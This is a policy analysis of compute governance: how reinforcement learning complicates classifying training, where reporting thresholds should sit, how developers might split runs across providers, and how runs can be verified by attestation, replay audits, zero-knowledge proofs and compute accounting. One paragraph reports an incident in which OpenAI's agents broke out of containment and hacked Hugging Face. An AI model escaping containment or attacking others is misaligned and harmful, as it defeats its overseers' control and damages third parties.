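### Why reinforcement learning is harder to classify

Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. A model writes many answers to a problem, a scoring system rates them, and the chips adjust the model's parameters to make good answers more likely. Writing the answers is inference, and developers run it with the same software that serves finished models to the public.

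This step can take up most of the run, though the share varies widely:

- *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that generating answers took 84 per cent of the time for a coding model and 91 per cent for a mathematics model. With longer answers it took more than 95 per cent.
- *SortedRL* (2026) puts generation at up to 70 per cent of computing resources.
- *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) measured 49 per cent of the time in an ordinary test and 58 per cent when the model reasoned at length.

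If a reinforcement learning run uses the same chips to alternate between writing answers and updating parameters, it resembles the disguised training that Rahman and Tajdari created by mixing in up to 20 times as much inference. Their classifier caught most of that training, so it might catch reinforcement learning too. But in some systems, as *ReFlow* (2026) describes, one group of chips generates answers while another updates the model. A classifier that examined only the first group would correctly report inference but miss that those chips were part of a training run. Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp list reinforcement learning among their tests.

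Traffic between the chips that generate answers and the chips that train the model could reveal the training run. The generating chips need updated parameters as the model changes, and they send their answers to the training chips instead of to the public. A provider that hosts both groups could look for this pattern, though it would be less clear if the model also practised using outside websites or tools.

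Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to estimate computation from chip-hours. The model generates text during this kind of training, and memory speed is the main limit on generation, so the chips do little arithmetic. Some also sit idle until the longest answer is finished. *RollPacker* (2025) found low chip utilisation in this stage.

A rough calculation shows how large the error could be. Suppose generation takes 90 per cent of the time, the chips reach 40 per cent utilisation during updates, and the model is trained once on all the text it generates. Training on a piece of text takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it, so generation adds a third to the arithmetic of the updates. Average utilisation is then about 5 per cent (0.1 × 0.4 × 4/3). The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would do about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, well below the EU threshold, but a provider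 that assumed 40 per cent utilisation throughout would report 3.1 × 10²⁵. If generation took half the time, the true figure would be about 2.1 × 10²⁵.

The label matters because the main legal thresholds count only training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of the European, American and British approaches covered inference. But the EU defines training broadly. Developers must include the compute they use to generate synthetic training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The compute used to generate answers that a model then learns from would seem to count as well. A European regulator would therefore need to know whether the chips were generating text for customers or for the model's own training, which is harder to establish than whether they were running inference.

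### What the records leave open

A regulator with the bill for 21.6 million chip-hours could learn which account rented the chips, when, in which data centre, and the most computing the chips could have done. It would have to rely on the provider's checks to identify the company behind the account. With power and traffic data, it could also judge fairly reliably that the chips spent most of their time on conventional training.

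The regulator still would not know whether the customer had trained one large model or ten smaller ones, or whether the work had succeeded. If the developer released a model six months later, the bill would not link it to those chips. The records also would not show what data the model was trained on. Biden's order set a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but a provider could not have applied it from metadata, because the two new classifiers detect training without identifying the training data.

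Heim and colleagues suggest that anyone renting a cluster large enough for frontier training should declare what it is for. The provider would compare the declaration with its records and investigate any mismatch. This would catch some lies. A developer that declared a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could not have used those 10,000 chips to train a 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP model in 90 days. But it could have used the declared amount of compute to train a different model on different data, and the provider's records would look the same.

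## Where should the reporting threshold sit, and what if a run is split to stay below it?

A provider can keep a running count of each customer's computing, but the count triggers a report only when it reaches a threshold set in law. American banks have had a similar threshold for cash since 1972. It stayed the same while prices rose, and customers split their cash into smaller amounts to stay below it. A compute threshold would have both problems, and it would become outdated much faster.

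### What each threshold counts

The cash threshold applies to each day separately. The European and Californian thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP apply to all the computation used to train a model, so a developer can't avoid them by training slowly. The American remote-access rule instead sets a capacity limit of 12,000,000 TPP.

Dividing that figure by 16 gives the speed for 16-bit numbers, in trillions of operations per second:

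12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

One H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so this is the speed of roughly 760 of them. At 40 per cent utilisation they would do 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take:

10²⁵ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or 386 days

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take ten times as long. Using 8-bit numbers would halve both times.

| Rented capacity, at 40 per cent utilisation | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
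|---|---|---|
| 760 H100s (12 million TPP), 16-bit numbers | 386 days | 10.6 years |
| 760 H100s, 8-bit numbers | 193 days | 5.3 years |
| 32,000 H100s (about 507 million TPP), 16-bit numbers | 9 days | 90 days |

The American threshold is therefore far too low to single out frontier training, since training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in three months takes more than 40 times that capacity. The low threshold is not a flaw, because the rule screens customers by where they are headquartered.

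Capacity has a practical advantage over total FLOP because the provider knows it when the customer signs the contract, whereas the total builds up over months. A law could require providers to identify customers above a capacity threshold before serving them, and to report customers whose running total of FLOP passes a second threshold.

### Two kinds of drift

Inflation brings more ordinary transactions above a fixed cash threshold. Prices rose about sevenfold between 1972 and 2023. GAO found that institutions filed about 62 per cent more currency transaction reports in fiscal year 2023 than in 2002, and considered inflation a likely contributor.

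Computing power grows much faster than prices. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate it grows sevenfold in about 20 months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave a lower figure in November 2026, 2.6 times in a year. The STREAMLINE Act would have the Treasury adjust the cash threshold every five years. Even at the lower rate, computing capacity would grow more than a hundredfold in that time.

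Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let developers build equally capable models with less training. The nearest equivalent in banking is a criminal who avoids cash-reporting rules by no longer using cash. The clearest evidence so far of this effect in AI is McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A commenter there pointed out that the company's largest models could still have used more, because the statement covers only "most" of them.

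Other developers still train on a much larger scale. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A threshold of 10²⁶ would easily cover OpenAI's leading model but miss some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier.

Developers can also make up for a smaller training run by having the finished model do more computing each time it answers. Ansari calls this the loophole that researchers have identified most clearly and lawmakers have addressed least.

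Because of both kinds of drift, a fixed threshold covers more models every year but misses more of the capable ones. This explains why informed people want to move it in opposite directions. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. The company had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's SB 53.

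McCandlish said the lower figure could affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. Companies seldom ask for rules that cover more of their own products, so the proposal deserves some weight. Complying would still be easier for a company of Anthropic's size than for a small competitor.

He also said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left unregulated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. But the law also narrowly defines which incidents developers must report, so a lower compute threshold might not have made the hack reportable.

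### How many models the thresholds cover

Published counts and forecasts date from 2025. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected how much computing the world would use for training and divided it among models of different sizes based on past patterns. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a similar method but counted only "notable" models, such as those with many users or record test scores.

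| Source and date | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning, count for April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| Epoch AI, forecast for the start of 2027 | No forecast given | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| Kumar and Manning, forecast for the end of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Epoch AI, forecast for 2030 | No forecast given | 235 (61 to 528) |

The ranges are wide, and even the counts are uncertain. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, but it had enough information to estimate the compute precisely for only nine. It could not rule out that another 22 models had also reached that level. For some models it inferred the compute from test scores, and when it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

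Kumar and Manning's database leaves out many smaller models, so their count of models above 10²⁵ is too low. But McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute. If they have made the same mistake about other companies, the forecasts for 10²⁶ are too high.

Either threshold would give a regulator a manageable number of reports. Even the highest forecast for 2028 is only 306 models, and American institutions file about that many currency transaction reports every eight minutes. Compute providers would file more reports, because a provider's running count also includes inference. Still, 10²⁵ FLOP would have cost about $35 million at the 2023 prices that Heim and Egan used, and a customer spending that much can afford to answer questions about its ownership.

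### The argument about compute thresholds

Both supporters and critics of compute thresholds see limits in using compute to judge models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the thresholds may be most useful as a first filter to find models that need a closer look, since better data and model designs also raise capability. Ansari takes much the same view. Sara Hooker, whose criticism Ansari summarises, goes further, arguing that the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable and that more compute does not always mean more risk.

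Her objection is strongest against laws that use compute to decide which models need expensive safety work. It is weaker against a know-your-customer rule, where passing the threshold leads only to an identity check and a short report. A threshold that is too low makes an honest company fill in a form and reveal roughly how much computing it bought, while one that is too high leaves the government unaware of a large developer. The second mistake is worse as long as the reports contain little, which favours a low threshold, perhaps 10²⁵ FLOP, though this argument weakens as the reports require more detail.

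Supporters' best argument is that a provider can see a large order for chips months before there is a model whose abilities anyone could test. A measure of capability would be more relevant to safety but less useful to a provider. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses one such measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed using it to set common limits on progress. In response, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures but warned that the measure misses much of what makes models capable. Only the developer can measure loss, so a provider could not use it to decide whom to report.

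Another option is a threshold that moves with the largest known training run. Kumar and Manning estimate that a law covering every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute would apply to 14 to 16 new models a year between 2025 and 2028. The regulator's workload would stay about the same. But the regulator would need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may want to keep secret, and publishing the threshold would reveal it. A single enormous run would also exempt other developers from the rule, even if their models were just as capable.

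Regular review, which Egan and Heim also wanted, is a simpler solution. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission change the Act's threshold, although Ansari notes that it sets no formula for doing so. If a law required an annual decision on the figure, with published reasons, the figure would be less likely to stay unchanged for decades, as the cash threshold has.

### How banks dealt with divided cash

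When banks began to enforce the cash rule seriously in the mid-1980s, more customers split up their deposits to avoid it. Congress made this a crime, called structuring, in 1986. It carries up to five years in prison, even if the money is legal.

The Treasury added an aggregation rule in 1987. A bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in or out on the same business day. The rule makes structuring harder within one bank, but it only covers what that bank knows. It also complicates reporting. Banks told GAO they sometimes couldn't tell which transactions to combine, and some police agencies said large combined reports about unrelated people did not help them.

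Courts had to decide how much a person must know to be guilty of structuring. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino in Reno $160,000 and learned that the casino would have to report a large cash payment. He went from bank to bank buying cheques for less than $10,000 each. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved he knew that structuring itself was illegal. Congress changed the law later that year so that prosecutors no longer had to prove this.

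The offence then caught many people who had done nothing else wrong. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined a sample of cases in which the Internal Revenue Service had seized money for suspected structuring, and found that in about nine out of ten the money came from lawful businesses. Congress responded in 2019 by limiting such seizures to cases where the money came from an illegal source or was structured to hide another crime.

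Large AI developers often have good reasons to rent from several companies, such as getting enough chips, bargaining over prices or avoiding dependence on one supplier. A law that treated the use of several providers as suspicious would produce reports about most of the industry. If legislators wanted an offence of compute structuring, they could limit it to developers that divide their work to avoid a report.

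### When a developer divides its computing

A developer could stay below a threshold by spreading its computing over several projects, accounts, companies or providers. Egan and Heim expected some developers to try this, and proposed making each provider responsible for noticing when one organisation posed as several customers. Many providers already look for this because customers also use multiple accounts to evade the providers' terms of service.

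Some ways of splitting a run are inefficient, because a large training run works best on a single cluster with fast connections. A provider that adds up all the computing used by each owner also doesn't need to know how many models that owner trained, because the total is the same however the work is divided.

Splitting a run across providers is harder to detect. Ansari observes that each provider has records only of its own customers, and that distinguishing training from other work becomes less accurate when a customer spreads the training over several providers. The American remote-access rule combines capacity across the linked data centres that Morrison Foerster describes, but it does not appear to add up what a customer rents from unconnected companies. It therefore resembles the 1987 cash rule, which combined transactions within a bank but not between banks.

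### How banks compare notes

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets American financial institutions voluntarily share information about customers they suspect of money laundering or terrorism. An institution registers with FinCEN, checks that the other institution has registered too, and may then ask, for example, whether both have received money from the same company. It may use the answer only for limited purposes, such as deciding whether to file a report or keep an account open. The law protects institutions that follow these rules from being sued for sharing the information. They may not tell each other that they have filed a suspicious activity report (SAR), unless they file it jointly. FinCEN encourages the practice but has published little evidence of how much crime it uncovers.

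In April 2024 Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, launched COSMIC, a central platform through which six large banks can exchange information about companies that show several warning signs. The banks concentrate on shell companies, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons proliferation. A bank can ask another for information, offer it unprompted, or place an alert about a customer on the platform. Sharing was voluntary at first. A law protects banks that share information properly, and the regulator expects them to give a customer a chance to explain before closing an account. There is little public evidence of COSMIC's effect on crime.

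Both systems reveal a customer's name to other banks, so they protect customers mainly by limiting when banks may share. In Project Aurora, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, tested whether encryption and related techniques could protect customers better. It created artificial payment data, hid money-laundering schemes in it and compared ways of finding them. In 2023 it reported that analysing protected data from many banks together found up to three times as many complex schemes as each bank working alone, with up to 80 per cent fewer false alarms.

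Those figures show what is possible under good conditions, since the researchers designed the criminals' behaviour themselves and the data had none of the errors found in real bank data. But Aurora searched for complicated patterns in millions of payments, while compute providers would only need to add up a few numbers for each customer.

### Adding totals without showing them

Suppose a developer has used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at one provider and 5 × 10²⁵ at another. Neither figure reaches a threshold of 10²⁶, but the total exceeds it. The providers could discover this by exchanging customer lists, but each would then learn who its competitor's customers were and how much they bought.

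Egan and Heim suggested private set intersection, which lets two parties find the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. The basic version isn't quite enough, because each provider would learn which of its customers also used the other, and because it doesn't compare amounts. In 2017 Google researchers described a version that adds up the values attached to matching entries, to measure how much people who saw an advertisement later spent in shops.

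Revealing the exact total would still disclose too much. If the second provider knew that a customer's total was 11 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that its own share was 5 × 10²⁵, it could subtract to find the other provider's share. The providers need to learn only whether the total passes the threshold. One way to do this is as follows, with all amounts in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

1. Each provider uses the same public formula to turn every customer's identification number into a code, then scrambles the code with its own secret key. The formula alone would not hide much, because a rival could apply it to a list of known AI companies and look for matches.
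2. The providers shuffle their lists and exchange them. Beside each scrambled code is the customer's total, encrypted so that only the provider that sent it can read it. The first provider's entry for the shared customer contains a 6, and the second provider's contains a 5.
3. Each provider scrambles the other's codes again with its own key. It makes no difference which key comes first, so the shared customer now has the same code on both lists. The encryption also allows a provider to add to a number that it cannot read, so each adds a secret random number to the other's totals. The second provider adds 40 to the 6, and the first adds 70 to the 5.
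4. The first provider gets its own list back, in a new order, and compares the codes with the second provider's. When it finds the match, each provider decrypts its own total, which now reads 46 for the first and 75 for the second. Neither can tell which of its customers this is.
5. Each provider subtracts the random number that it added to the other's total. The first is left with 46 − 70 = −24 and the second with 75 − 40 = 35. These add up to 11, but neither number reveals anything without the other.
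6. The providers feed the two numbers into a joint encrypted calculation that tests whether their sum is greater than 10. It returns only "yes".

In practice the random numbers would be much larger, so the masked totals would reveal nothing about the real ones. The arithmetic would be quick, because even a large provider has few customers near the threshold. A more elaborate protocol could include more providers.

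The providers would still learn a little, including how many large customers they shared, and a provider with only one such customer could guess which it was. If that customer had used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a "yes" would mean it had used more than 4 × 10²⁵ elsewhere. Repeating the test every week would narrow the range. A dishonest provider could also enter a false total for a rival's customer to find out how much that customer bought, so the rules would have to limit the number of tests and let an auditor check providers' totals.

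The answer is useful only if someone also learns the customer's name. Each entry could include the name, encrypted so that only the regulator could read it, and the providers would pass it on only after a "yes".

A regulator could avoid all this by requiring every provider to report customers above a lower figure, such as 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and adding up the totals itself. This would be easier to build and check, and the providers would learn nothing about each other's business. But the state would hold records on many developers that never reached the real threshold. The choice depends on whether developers would rather trust a regulator with those records or trust competing providers to run the protocol honestly.

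### When the names don't match

The method fails if the developer rents from the first provider under its own name and from the second through a subsidiary, and encryption cannot fix this. The two customers get unrelated codes, so the providers find no match and neither learns that the combined total has passed 10²⁶. Even a difference in spelling would have this effect if the providers used names instead of identification numbers.

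Both providers therefore have to trace the customer to the same ultimate parent or beneficial owner and enter that owner's number. For companies, they could use the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that banks worldwide already use. If one provider enters the subsidiary's number and the other enters the parent's, the protocol fails just as it would if the customer had given two false names.

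When Egan and Heim made their proposal, they expected a new federal register to help. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in January 2021, required most small companies in the United States to tell FinCEN who owned or controlled them. The Treasury expected about 32 million companies to report, starting in January 2024. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States, and in August 2026 it made the exemption permanent. The duty now applies only to foreign companies registered to do business there.

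American providers would therefore have to establish ownership themselves, as banks do. Since 2018 banks have had to ask most corporate customers to name anyone who owns at least 25 per cent of the company and one person who controls it. Banks may generally rely on the answer unless they have reason to doubt it. That would be a weak way to detect a developer hiding its connection to another customer. Egan and Heim suggested that government staff could investigate some customers directly and make spot checks, which is realistic when so few companies buy computing on this scale. In some other countries providers could start from an official register. Britain has published the names of people with significant control over companies since 2016, though false entries have been a persistent problem.

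### The antitrust question

Competition law is another obstacle. If cloud companies told each other how much each customer bought, they could use the information to keep prices high or avoid competing for each other's customers. American antitrust law can therefore restrict such exchanges even when the companies have a good reason for them.

Egan and Heim saw a hopeful precedent in cybersecurity. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and Congress exempted it by law the following year. But information about a hacker's methods reveals little about a company's prices or sales, whereas a customer's total compute is close to a sales figure. The encrypted comparison would reduce the risk considerably, because the providers would never see each other's totals.

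Egan and Heim asked the two agencies to publish guidance on sharing information about compute customers. Later, in December 2024, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors, without replacing them. A provider's lawyers would probably want protection in a statute before allowing even an encrypted comparison. Section 314(b) offers a model for the wording, but it covers only financial institutions, so Congress would have to pass a separate law for compute providers.

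## Can a developer prove facts about a training run without revealing it?

A compute provider has no record of what a customer's chips computed, and the customer doesn't want anyone to have one. A regulator therefore can't check a report about a training run the way it can check a bank's report against account statements. Cryptographers and hardware engineers have proposed several ways for a developer to prove particular facts about a run while keeping the rest secret.

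### What a regulator might want proved

Three claims matter most:

- The run used less than a stated number of FLOP.
- A particular model came from the run that the developer declared.
- No other large run took place on the same chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checks on declared uses of computing power from checks that no use has gone undeclared. Good evidence about the work a developer has declared to the regulator can establish the size of a run and the origin of a model. But evidence about one run can't show that there was no other, because a developer could prove every detail of a modest run while training a much larger model on other machines.

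### Fingerprints and signatures

Most of the proposed methods rely on hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 256 bits long, that serves as its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a secure hash function, nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same fingerprint.

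A developer that gives a regulator a file's fingerprint has made a commitment, because it can't later swap the file for another. The fingerprint should also keep the contents secret, but someone who guessed the contents of a short file, such as a single FLOP total, could hash the guess and compare the two fingerprints. Developers prevent this by adding a long random number, called a salt, to the file before hashing it.

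A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs a message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows who issued a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true.

### Attestation and confidential computing

Confidential computing keeps a customer's code and data encrypted from the company that owns the machine. Attestation lets someone elsewhere check that this protection is on and which software the machine has loaded. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes the mechanism, which for a training run would work like this:

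1. The manufacturer burns a unique secret number into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from it, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the machine starts, it hashes each layer of software that it loads, from the firmware up to the application.
3. The regulator sends the machine a new random number.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the hashes and the random number.
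5. The regulator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. The random number shows that the report is not an old one.

To prove the size of a run, the developer and the regulator could agree on a small metering program that runs beside the training code. It would count operations and release only a signed statement that the total was below the limit. The regulator would inspect the metering program but see only a cryptographic fingerprint of the training code.

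Baker and colleagues describe a more ambitious version in which chips sign certificates stating which code and data produced a model. To show that there was no other run, the chips would have to accept only system software that always issues certificates, so that a developer couldn't suppress one. Nobody yet knows how to recognise a model's parameters in memory when the developer is trying to disguise them.

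Confidential computing slows training moderately on a single machine. Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the effect on eight Nvidia B200 chips for *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Training took 11 to 13 per cent longer in the two best set-ups, and 24 per cent longer when part of the work used 8-bit numbers. At 13 per cent, a 90-day run would take about 102 days. All of the extra time came from encrypted communication between chips. The measurements come from Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in the technology, and do not test its security.

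A frontier run uses thousands of such machines. Confidential mode stops network equipment from writing directly into an AI chip's memory, which is the usual fast route, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows training across several machines. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), attestation also doesn't yet let a customer of a recent multi-chip Nvidia system verify the software that manages the connections between chips, or the routes it has set.

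Attestation is already in limited use for testing finished models. Baker and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. But Ansari examined the services through which four AI vendors sell access to their models and found that none offered customers Nvidia's confidential computing.

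### A separate processor to watch the chip

Attestation relies on security features inside the AI chip, whose designers care mainly about speed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second, simpler chip. This "guarantee processor" would sit in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and have access to all the data and instructions going in and out. Anyone could inspect its design.

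Guarantee processors in different machines could combine their records. If 20,000 of them each counted the operations on one chip, they could add the counts over encrypted links and release a single signed statement that training the model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither the regulator nor the provider would learn the exact figure.

If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its signing key and could also permanently disable the AI chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers enclosures around anything from a single chip to a rack or more. One option derives the key from tiny physical irregularities in the enclosure, so damaging the enclosure corrupts the key. Any design has to let out a lot of heat.

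The same device could refuse to run work that broke a rule, or stop working unless it received a software update every few months. A developer might accept signed statements about its runs but object to giving someone else the ability to stop them. The device would not need this ability if the rule only required reports.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are still a proposal. Ansari cites researchers who found no working prototypes of on-chip metering. Another estimate he cites is that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to have such features. The counters in today's chips would not be an adequate substitute, because they were designed for debugging and are not protected against an owner who wants to falsify them.

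### Repeating parts of a run

Another approach is to keep records during training and check some of them afterwards. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a version for AI regulation in 2023. Chips would occasionally save snapshots of the model's parameters, developers would keep enough information to show how each snapshot arose, and inspectors would check a sample. Later designs have filled in the steps:

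1. Before training, the developer commits to its code, the model's starting parameters and the order of the training data.
2. During training, it regularly saves a snapshot and sends the regulator the fingerprint. The snapshot has to contain everything needed to resume the run, including the position in the data and the state of the random-number generator.
3. When training ends, the developer seals the list of fingerprints so that it can't change any of them.
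4. Only then does a random draw select which segments to check. A segment is the training between one snapshot and the next.
5. A computing cluster that both sides trust loads the snapshot at the start of a selected segment and checks its fingerprint. It repeats the training and compares the result with the next snapshot.
6. The cluster tells the regulator only whether the segment passed.

The segments to be repeated have to be drawn last, because a developer that knew the selection in advance could run only those segments honestly. The cluster can also count the operations in each segment it repeats. Multiplying the count per segment by the total number of segments gives the size of the run, and the cluster can report only whether that total is below the limit.

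#### How many segments to check

Suppose 1 per cent of the segments are false. A single random check misses them 99 per cent of the time, and 300 checks all miss with a probability of:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The chance of finding at least one false segment is therefore about 95 per cent. In a long run, this chance hardly depends on the total number of segments. The regulator needs more checks if a smaller share of the segments is false. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1 per cent of segments were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one.

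If a developer divided a run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP into 30,000 segments, 300 of them would contain 1 per cent of the computing. A trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s could repeat those 300 in about 17 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

Random checks are much less likely to catch a single large lie. A developer could train a big model in secret and then declare a small run that appears to end in the same model. Every segment could be genuine except one, in which the parameters jump to those of the secret model. With 30,000 segments, 300 random checks would find the jump only 1 per cent of the time.

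The cluster should therefore also measure the change between consecutive snapshots and repeat the segments with the largest changes, much as researchers proposed in 2021 in a scheme called proof-of-learning. If the developer spread the jump over thousands of segments to make each change look normal, the random checks could catch any of those false segments.

In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) tested how well such clues work in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. They picked out suspicious steps using each step's reported loss (a measure of the model's error) and the size of its update. In tests where the trainer had used the wrong learning rate, this cut audit time by 49 and 67 per cent compared with purely random checks. But when the trainer had skipped updates, only 1 of the 15 skipped steps looked suspicious, and in one test the audit took 38 per cent longer.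 Clues can usefully supplement random checks but can't replace them.

#### Getting the same answer twice

Repeating a segment of training may not give exactly the same result, because computers round numbers as they calculate, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. These differences grow over many training steps. A checker that demands an exact match may therefore reject honest work, but allowing a margin lets a dishonest operator make small changes undetected. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) warn that an operator could hide many such changes within the margin, so they keep a running total of the differences they tolerate.

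Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed the differences altogether in *OPEN-1B*. They trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), using 48 H100s. Anyone can repeat any of the run's 80,957 steps on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same result. The run used about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 1/30,000 of California's threshold, and took about five times as long as it would have with the usual software.

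A regulator could avoid much of that overhead by using the same type of chip as the developer. Donaghy and colleagues wanted identical results on different kinds of hardware, which is harder than getting them on the same kind. Xia and colleagues exactly reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that makes inference repeatable in a frontier model, supposedly with little loss of speed.

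#### What the trusted cluster sees

The regulator receives only fingerprints and results, but the trusted cluster needs the developer's code, data and parameters. The auditor in *ReplayAudit* sees the model and data, and Donaghy and colleagues published their own model and data. Neither test therefore shows that a developer could keep its secrets.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system closer to what an AI developer would want, which lets a client check that a company has fine-tuned a private model as agreed. The company trains on ordinary chips and gives the client fingerprints of the intermediate results. The client later selects small blocks of the training run, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps. A secure area of a processor on the company's premises recalculates those blocks and returns only the outcome, so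 the model's parameters never leave the premises. The client still has to trust the processor's maker.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a trusted cluster. The developer would publish a proof that it had carried out a calculation correctly, and anyone could check the proof without seeing the data or repeating the work.

Checking a calculation can be far quicker than doing it. Suppose a developer multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and columns, and says the answer is C. Repeating the work in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. A checker can choose a random list of 1,000 numbers, r, and test whether A × (B × r) equals C × r, which takes only three million. If C is wrong, the two results will almost always differ. Zero-knowledge systems apply related tests to committed values, so the checker doesn't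 see A, B or C.

Producing the proof is the slow part, because the developer has to express every operation in every training step as equations over whole numbers. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. At that rate, proving as many steps as OPEN-1B's training used would take more than two years, even if each step were no bigger than VGG-11's.

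Ge and colleagues report that such proofs in some cases require more than 1,000 times as much computation as the training itself, for models with only 10 million parameters. At 1,000 times, proving a run that used 20,000 chips for 90 days would need 20 million chips for another 90 days.

Researchers have produced proofs for language models by proving narrower claims. *VeriLoRA* (2025) presents the first zero-knowledge proof system for LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. Liang and colleagues instead have the developer commit to a finished model, let an auditor choose some text, and then prove how well that model predicts it, without proving anything about the training. For the largest model they tested, with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds and checking them took less than half a second. Such a proof could support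 a claim about what a model can do, but it doesn't show how much compute went into the model or which run produced it.

A simple statement about a training run takes much less computation to prove than the training itself. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, note that some cryptocurrencies already use zero-knowledge proofs to show that secret transactions are valid. In the same way, a provider could sign a commitment to each month's chip-hours, and the customer could prove that the total was below a limit without revealing any month's figure. The regulator would have to trust the provider's records, but it would not need a proof of the training itself. For a rule about the size of runs, this is the most practical use of zero-knowledge proofs today.

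### Compute accounting

The methods so far reveal little about work the developer hasn't declared. To look for such work, an inspector can use compute accounting, which means counting the chips, working out how much computation they could have done, and checking that the declared work accounts for all of it.

Take a data centre with 100,000 H100s. Over 90 days it has 216 million chip-hours available. The developer declares 130 million for a training run, 65 million for serving customers, and 10 million for repairs and idle time, which leaves 11 million unexplained. At 40 per cent utilisation, those hours could hold:

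11 million × 3.6 × 10¹⁸ × 0.4 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The unexplained 5 per cent is enough for a run above the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 69 million chip-hours, nearly a third of the total. Larger data centres need more exact accounts, because in one seven times this size, about as big as the largest in Epoch AI's records, 5 per cent could hide a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

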